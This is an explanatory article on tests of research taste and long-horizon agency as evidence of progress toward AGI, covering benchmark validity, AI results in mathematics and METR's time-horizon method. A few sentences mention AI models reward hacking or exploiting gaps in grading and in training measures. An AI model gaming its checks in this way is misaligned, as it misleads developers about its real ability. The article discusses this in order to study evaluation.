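# Tests of research taste and long-horizon agency as signs of approaching AGI

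## What the tests are meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary in ways that matter for testing. Researchers track progress towards AGI mainly through benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that are the same for every model and scored by a fixed rule. Most benchmarks consist of short problems with answers a program can check, and models now solve many of the hardest. Much intellectual work is different. A research project can take months, and researchers have to work out which question to ask. If they choose the wrong one, they tend to find out late.

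Long-horizon agency and research taste matter a great deal in research, but short problems hardly test them. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue a goal through many decisions that depend on one another, when feedback comes late and plans may need to change. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before doing the work. Tests of these abilities cost more than ordinary benchmarks and are harder to grade. How well their results indicate the distance to AGI depends on several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

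### Benchmarks, agents and scaffolds

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", the thing its builders want to know about. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the key. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so the benchmark's value depends on how well the word problems represent it. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, and they use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it.

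Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 32.4% included a human baseline, meaning people's measured performance, for comparison, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample stops at 2024, so practice may have improved since.

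Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is about the ceiling, because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The test is now saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* declares the old kind of benchmark obsolete (text only, easy to grade, short, and with human experts still ahead) and recommends relaxing one of these requirements at a time. Tests of agency drop the requirement that tasks be short, and tests of taste usually drop easy grading as well.

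Longer tasks call for an agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It might run a program, read the error message, edit the code and try again. The software around the model, called its scaffold or harness, supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks. It often also enforces a token budget, which limits how much text, counted in word fragments, the model may read and write in one attempt.

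Scaffolds can greatly change a score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a similar gap for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

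It isn't obvious whether a model's ability should be measured with or without its tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The paper concedes that this is awkward, since counting the tools as part of the system's ability is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

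### Why checkable skills improve fastest

A verifiable task is one where success can be checked quickly and objectively, usually by a program. An open-ended task has no single right answer or fixed method, and judging success takes expertise. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are easy and hard to verify. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, whereas testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing one takes a moment. Preparation can make a task easier to verify. For example, an answer key or a thorough set of software tests makes it trivial to check solutions to a hard problem.

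The distinction matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training procedure makes the kinds of steps that led to success more likely. The checker must be fast, cheap to run and hard to fool. A mathematics problem with a known answer can provide a reward within seconds, millions of times, while the choice of a thesis topic provides perhaps one reward, years later, and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good.

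Wei turns this into a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. Training goes best when people agree on what a good solution is and the check takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks real quality closely, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The law is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the proportion. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, makes the same point in terms of how far an AI can "practice" something.

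Most of the properties that make a task good for practice also make it convenient to use in a benchmark. A high score may therefore reflect heavy practice on that kind of task, even if no test questions or answers got into the training data.

How far such practice carries over to other work is disputed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues argue that training on automatically checked rewards does not naturally extend to fields such as law, biology or business. The usual workaround is to have a second model act as judge, but they warn that this invites reward hacking, in which a model gets the score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers some evidence for wider transfer. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on, and in one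 test of building large programs they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. Epoch AI still regards transfer to harder-to-verify tasks as an open question, and tests of research taste are partly a way to answer it.

### Taste, and what an experiment is worth

A doctoral student might have ideas for five experiments but money for only two. If two of the five would work and nobody yet knows which, a student who picks at random gets 0.8 successes on average and has a three in ten chance of getting none. With perfect judgement, the student gets two successes, 2.5 times the average from random picking, on the same budget and with the same lab skill.

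Choosing from a list is only part of taste, which also includes thinking of ideas like the five on the list. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides the skill into coming up with promising proposals more often and telling better proposals from worse ones. The AI Futures Project, in *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), also includes learning from experimental results. If the student's first experiment fails in an informative way, the best use of the remaining money may be an idea that wasn't on the list.

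The student also needs long-horizon agency to order materials in time, notice in the third week that a control has gone wrong, decide whether to start again, and keep track of the deadline. A student can have either ability without the other. One may carry out a pointless project flawlessly, while another may have excellent ideas and finish none of them. A test that reports only the final result can't show which ability is missing.

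Forecasters care about taste because of what it does to computing power. Trying out an idea in AI research often means training a model, and computing time is scarce. As a rough approximation,

progress = number of experiments × average value of an experiment.

Better research taste raises the average value of a laboratory's experiments, so it can substitute for the computing power needed to run more of them. If a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments and 10 turn out useful, choosing well enough to make it 20 yields as many useful results as doubling the hardware. This is only approximate, because good ideas run out and some need one very large experiment instead of many small ones.

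In the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this effect becomes decisive once AI does all the coding. Faster coding then helps less and less because experiments have to wait for hardware, and more of the progress comes from improving taste. One of the group's forecasters calls the speed at which AI improves at taste by far the most important parameter for what follows. Lowering a colleague's value for it from 3.0 to 2.1, with everything else unchanged, increased the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The evidence for such values is thin, since the forecasters estimated them from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. Direct tests of taste would therefore be useful.

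Some forecasts depend less on taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation research group METR, finds that existing trends in computing power and automation would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste. A poor result on a taste test is therefore weak evidence that progress will be slow.

### What each definition of AGI would require

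OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To show that a system meets this definition, a test would have to cover a wide range of paid work, let the system work on its own, and compare its results with those of professionals. No single benchmark comes close to doing this. Tests of long-horizon agency are relevant to the autonomy part of the definition.

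In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues draw on psychology to define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. They say that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of this type leave out autonomous agency, so a system might satisfy one without ever having run a project.

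*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a separate objection to adding up scores for the ten abilities, which is that strengths can hide a crippling weakness. It proposes averages that penalise imbalance, such as the geometric mean, where a single zero brings the whole score to zero. The objection applies to scores like 57% but not to 100%, which a system can reach only by having no gaps.

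ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of this ability has to use tasks that are new to the model and measure how much experience it needs to master them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, arguing that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

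Definitions of AGI vary widely. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others.

### From a score to AGI

Suppose a model does very well on a set of machine-learning experiments. Concluding that AGI is near takes three inferences: that the score reflects an ability, that the ability carries over to real work, and that success at real work means AGI is near. Someone who gives each inference an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a 51% chance.

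A high score does not show that a model has the ability being tested if the model had seen the answers, cheated, or practised a narrow format. A low score can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, looked worse than it was because its scaffold failed to retain information. Even without these problems, a test may measure something other than the ability it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests checking whether results on one mathematics benchmark track results on another better than they track results on a history quiz. If they don't, there is little reason to think that either benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

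Doing well on a test differs from doing real work because test designers remove the parts of a task that are hard to grade. Lee points out that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. In Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, though habit could explain some of that. Burnell and colleagues accept that their cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow.

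A model that did real research well would have shown skill in only one line of work. Benchmark scores in different fields rise together closely enough that Epoch AI combines them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. How much success at research tells us about other fields depends on why the scores rise together. They may share an underlying factor, something like IQ in people, in which case success at research is also evidence about ability in law and accounting. Or companies may simply be buying training data for every field at once, in which case a field they neglect could lag far behind. Epoch AI leaves the question open. Some forecasters argue instead that an AI that can do AI research might go on to build whatever is missing, but that is a prediction about later systems and needs separate evidence.

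Judging how near AGI is adds a further difficulty. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark results may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. A ranking doesn't show how far any model is from AGI. METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, are one attempt to supply a scale.

Four questions help to locate the weak step in any particular test.

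1. What decisions must the model make? If the instructions already fix the question, the method and the measure of success, a high score reflects good execution. Taste comes in only where the model can choose badly and lose by it.
2. Who or what grades the result? A program is consistent but restricts the test to what a program can check. Experts can judge much more, at greater cost and with some disagreement, and a model acting as judge may be open to manipulation.
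3. What do people achieve on the same task, and which people? Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a sensible yardstick for attention or memory. For research taste the comparison has to be with working researchers, given the same time and tools.
4. How could a model score well without the ability? It might remember a published answer, exploit a gap in the grading, or make so many cheap attempts that one succeeds by luck. Or the people who wrote the scaffold may have made the difficult choices already.

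## Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the field where AI has advanced furthest, and it provides three kinds of evidence about what models can do. The first is performance on exam questions, whose answers the examiners already know. The second is solutions to open problems, which mathematicians have posed but not solved. The third and rarest kind shows whether a model can choose worthwhile new problems or build new theories, the part of mathematics that depends most on research taste. Nearly all the famous AI results of autumn 2026 are solutions to open problems.

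### Exams

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AI solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. According to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems*, three of the solutions took three days, far longer than pupils are allowed. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose reasoning model, solved five problems and reached the gold-medal standard, as Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reported.

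Some people had expected it to be a turning point when an AI won olympiad gold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could do this would be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark, and Patel accepts in *Grant Sanderson* that this was right.

Epoch AI designed a harder exam, FrontierMath, to stay difficult for longer. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, many at research level, with answers that a program can check. The best models solved under 2% of them when the exam came out in late 2024. By October 2026, OpenAI's existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, and the company was giving its models more unsolved problems instead, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

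Daily work in theoretical physics has changed in a similar way. Tilloy (2026), in *The short age of dragon riders*, reports that since about August public models with a good scaffold have been better than most theoretical physicists, Tilloy included, at most technical tasks. They carry out long calculations, work out proofs and turn well-posed problems into code, which is most of what doctoral students used to do. They remain worse than the best researchers at coming up with good questions and getting out of dead ends, though Tilloy doubts that this gap will last. This account is one physicist's impression.

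### Open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One of them settles a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

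People therefore did little once a run had started, but they had already spent decades working out which questions were worth asking. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medalist, found that the release had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Another mathematician, who was applying for jobs, spent the next morning rewriting his research plan because the model had answered the questions in it.

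In September, OpenAI had solved an even more famous problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that the run took 88 hours, and notes that in 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the prize problems "totally inaccessible to computers". According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing into a group of problems after rumours that its competitor Anthropic was about to solve one or two from the prize list.

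Mathematicians can trust results that arrive at this speed because of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Every step of a Lean proof has to follow from the axioms or from something already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. About 300 of OpenAI's October results have passed a formal check, and the company has promised to correct any errors in the rest. A Lean check doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting, or whether someone translated it wrongly into code and proved something easier.

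#### The Riemann hypothesis

Both the power of these checks and the difficulty of crediting the work are clearest in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

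AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August, Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The November proof shows that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and it extends the result to a wider family of functions.

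Alpöge chose the problem. After graduating in 2014, he told an interviewer that solving it was his dream. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), drawing on Alpöge's four-page note, reports that serious work began on 6 October and that the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November. Alpöge set the direction, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Near the end Claude was well ahead of him, and the proof uses methods he doesn't yet fully understand.

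He has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders can't tell how often he steered Claude away from a bad idea. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* As a test of long-horizon agency, six weeks of work with an expert choosing the direction is very different from six weeks of work alone.

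The correctness of the proof is not in doubt. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in a statement reprinted by IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

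#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets them all. With n variables, there are 2^n possible settings. Some algorithms are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. An algorithm that always finishes in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, would refute it.

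OpenAI's model found such an algorithm on 16 October, and the proof passed a check in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, but it is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. An internal Claude model reached an almost identical proof on the same day. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that the model found the core algorithm with no human input. Three researchers then spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

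This case is better evidence of independent problem-solving than the Riemann proof, since nobody was steering Claude. It also involved a decision that people might have got wrong, which was whether to try to refute the hypothesis at all. Most computer scientists believed it and hundreds of papers relied on it, so a sensible researcher would have hesitated to spend years on a refutation. Ryan Williams of MIT, a longtime sceptic, felt vindicated, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. A model doesn't necessarily need his instinct, though. If attempts take few resources, it can try both to prove a statement and to refute it.

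#### A record that rose by search

Progress on elliptic curves has been more limited. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Finding more curves, with or without AI, can't settle this, because every record is compatible with both answers. Answering the question would take a new idea about why ranks grow or stop growing.

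### Counting the failures

The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing OpenAI's 372 families of results by its 4,000 problems, which gives 9%. One family can contain several results, and OpenAI published only those it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The real rate could be much higher if the model also solved many dull problems.

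The average of three hours per result leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken one three-hour attempt, the whole exercise would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 for every published family. That is about ten times the reported average, though still little time compared with years of human work.

A complete record of a smaller project is more informative because it shows both the breadth of an AI system and the modest size of each advance. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it made small improvements on the best known solution to 23, matched the best on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

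Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems lists unsolved problems in advance, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Every model gets the same list, and a problem that no model solves still counts in the results. The benchmark has to leave out questions whose answers no program can check, and these make up a good deal of mathematics.

Mathematicians have asked the companies for similar openness. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged them to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used for each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group later asked how the companies select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. In October, OpenAI published estimates of computing and the number of problems attempted,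 but not its prompts.

### New problems and new theories

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof might be an exception. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because solving it would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

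It is too early to know whether the November proof contains a new theory. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that OpenAI's earlier result on the zeta function used many ideas that people had toyed with, but that the November proof seemed at first glance to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said nobody could yet tell how much of it was theory-building and how much was existing technique. If it does contain a new theory, Claude and Alpöge have done something that Ord had seen little sign of. Otherwise, they used persistence and a very wide knowledge of old concepts to solve a problem that seemed to demand new ones.

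Both possibilities should make people less confident about which problems require taste. Shortly before the proof, Tao speculated that it might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The August result about zeros is a small sign of research taste. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. All of the roughly 650 ideas in the first round failed, but the attempt led to progress on a related question that nobody had set. Recognising when a failed project has produced something valuable is an important research skill. The paper, which names Claude (2026) as its author, credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, so the decision to change course may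 not have been Claude's alone.

Theories are much harder to test than proofs because it can take so long to find out whether a theory is right. Patel's *Terence Tao* gives an example from astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but he made the orbits circular, and his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one. A training procedure that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy. Astronomers held on to the better theory through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can fully describe, let alone turn into a reward.

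One way to avoid the delay is to test whether a model can rediscover a known theory. Patel suggests training a model only on text written before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. The examiners would know the answer, but the model couldn't have read it. They would have to be careful with hints, since a prompt mentioning curved space would give away much of the idea.

### What mathematics implies for AI research

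In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that the mathematical results are a preview of what will happen to AI research, because models have become extremely good at well-scoped problems and such problems matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than one idea like group theory. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, and they can use a method without understanding why it works. In reply to Ord, Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions.

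In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that narrow skill at AI research would produce better learning methods, which would then make models more capable in general. This is the main reason he now expects superintelligence by 2030. The argument does not require mathematical skill to carry over directly to everything else, and Patel accepts that a model able to solve a Millennium problem still can't do his video editor's job.

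Two features of the results support him. The first is that a model can't have memorised the answer to a question nobody had answered, though whether anyone had answered it needs checking case by case. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had in fact found existing solutions in the literature. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* explains that the website listed the problems as open only because the person running it knew of no solution. Such a mistake is implausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. Models do rely on remembered techniques, but so do people, and Patel sees the ability to connect ideas from many fields as just what AI research needs.

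Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Its central ingredient, a mechanism called attention, was already in use. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. That looks easier in hindsight than it was, because in 2015 there were many promising ingredients and it was hard to know which to combine. A model with enough computing power could get around this by testing a great many combinations, so it matters a lot how much computing power each test needs.

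Long proofs also require a model to choose an approach, notice when it has failed and try something else. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is good evidence that Claude can do this, because it needed no guidance. However, the setting was unusually easy because it lacked some of the conditions that make long-horizon agency hard elsewhere. A proof attempt doesn't involve waiting for deliveries or persuading colleagues, the axioms stay the same, and the model can abandon a bad idea without having damaged anything.

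Sceptics can reply that people supplied the goal in all these cases. Patel answers that AI research has ready-made goals too. One is the loss on unseen text, which measures how badly a model predicts writing that wasn't in its training data. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replies that choosing the measure is most of the work, because a model will exploit any gap between the measure and what its developers want.

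Patel has a good point about general methods. The transformer was invented for translation but also turned out to help with images and much else, so a real advance tends to show up on many measures at once. That makes a false advance easier to spot, but somebody still has to decide what to try when the measures disagree or all stop improving. METR's judgement tasks are meant to test such decisions.

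Exact checking is a more serious difference, because it makes luck useful. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is

1 − 0.99^k,

which reaches about 95% after 300 attempts. In mathematics Lean then picks out the proof that works. Now suppose that the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. The same 300 attempts yield on average three real successes and three false ones, and the researcher can't tell them apart without more work. Experiments in AI are often like this. A method can look better by chance, or help a small model and do nothing for a large one. Repeating the experiment on a larger scale deals with both problems, but uses up scarce computing power.

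Attempts are also much cheaper in mathematics than in AI research. OpenAI's average result needed only about three hours' worth of computing. Patel helped to run a fairly modest study, which found that better data explains more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs do. The graphics processors for it cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000. At that price a laboratory can't try everything, so the ability to pick the right experiment matters more than it did for OpenAI's 4,000 problems. Patel's comparison with mathematics holds up much better where small experiments reliably predict large ones.

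Unreported failures are the weakest objection to the argument. A single proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that a person and a model together can produce one, however many attempts failed first. The failures matter for predicting how often a model will succeed on the next problem and at what cost, which a laboratory would want to know before handing its research over to AI.

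## METR's time horizons for software and research tasks

METR gives each model the same set of tasks and times skilled people on them too. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's chart of the rise is probably the most cited evidence about the speed of AI progress.

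The longer tasks require a model to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them, so they test long-horizon agency. They hardly test research taste, because METR sets the goal and the measure of success in advance. In November 2026, METR published results on some new tasks that leave more to the model's judgement.

### How the measurement works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps of software work that take people 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from the HCAST collection and take people between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and METR counts each as eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular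 simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

The measurement has four steps.

1. METR times people with relevant expertise on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow person can't distort much.
2. The model, working in a scaffold with tools, attempts each task several times. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, a run succeeds if it reaches a level that people reached.
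3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

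If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the formula gives it a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 14% for a 16-hour task. At the task length where it succeeds 80% of the time, p is 0.8, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, so the model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 2^2.3, or about 5, which makes it 24 minutes. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

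A model can have a 50% success rate at a given task length because it solves some tasks reliably and almost never solves others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon on the first suite. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, in which case at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, six attempts would solve about two-thirds of the tasks, and more attempts would add little.

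Despite its name, a 16-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

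Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed as horizons grew. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed and 8 from giving up too early. Of 32 failures by o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released a year later, 2 came from repeating a failed action and 16 from giving up too early. The comparison is not quite fair to o1, which failed on harder tasks because it had solved the easier ones. Still, it suggests that models got better at adapting after a mistake before they got better at persisting, a difference that a single time-horizon figure doesn't show.

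### From 170 tasks to near-saturation

On the original suite, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues projected that if this trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR then built a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the other 26. Errors in those estimates matter a great deal for the newest models, because these long tasks determine where the models' success curves cross 50%.

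The new suite changed the estimates for models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | Horizon on the first suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

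Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and concedes it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR happened to collect, though the change was within the uncertainty it had already reported.

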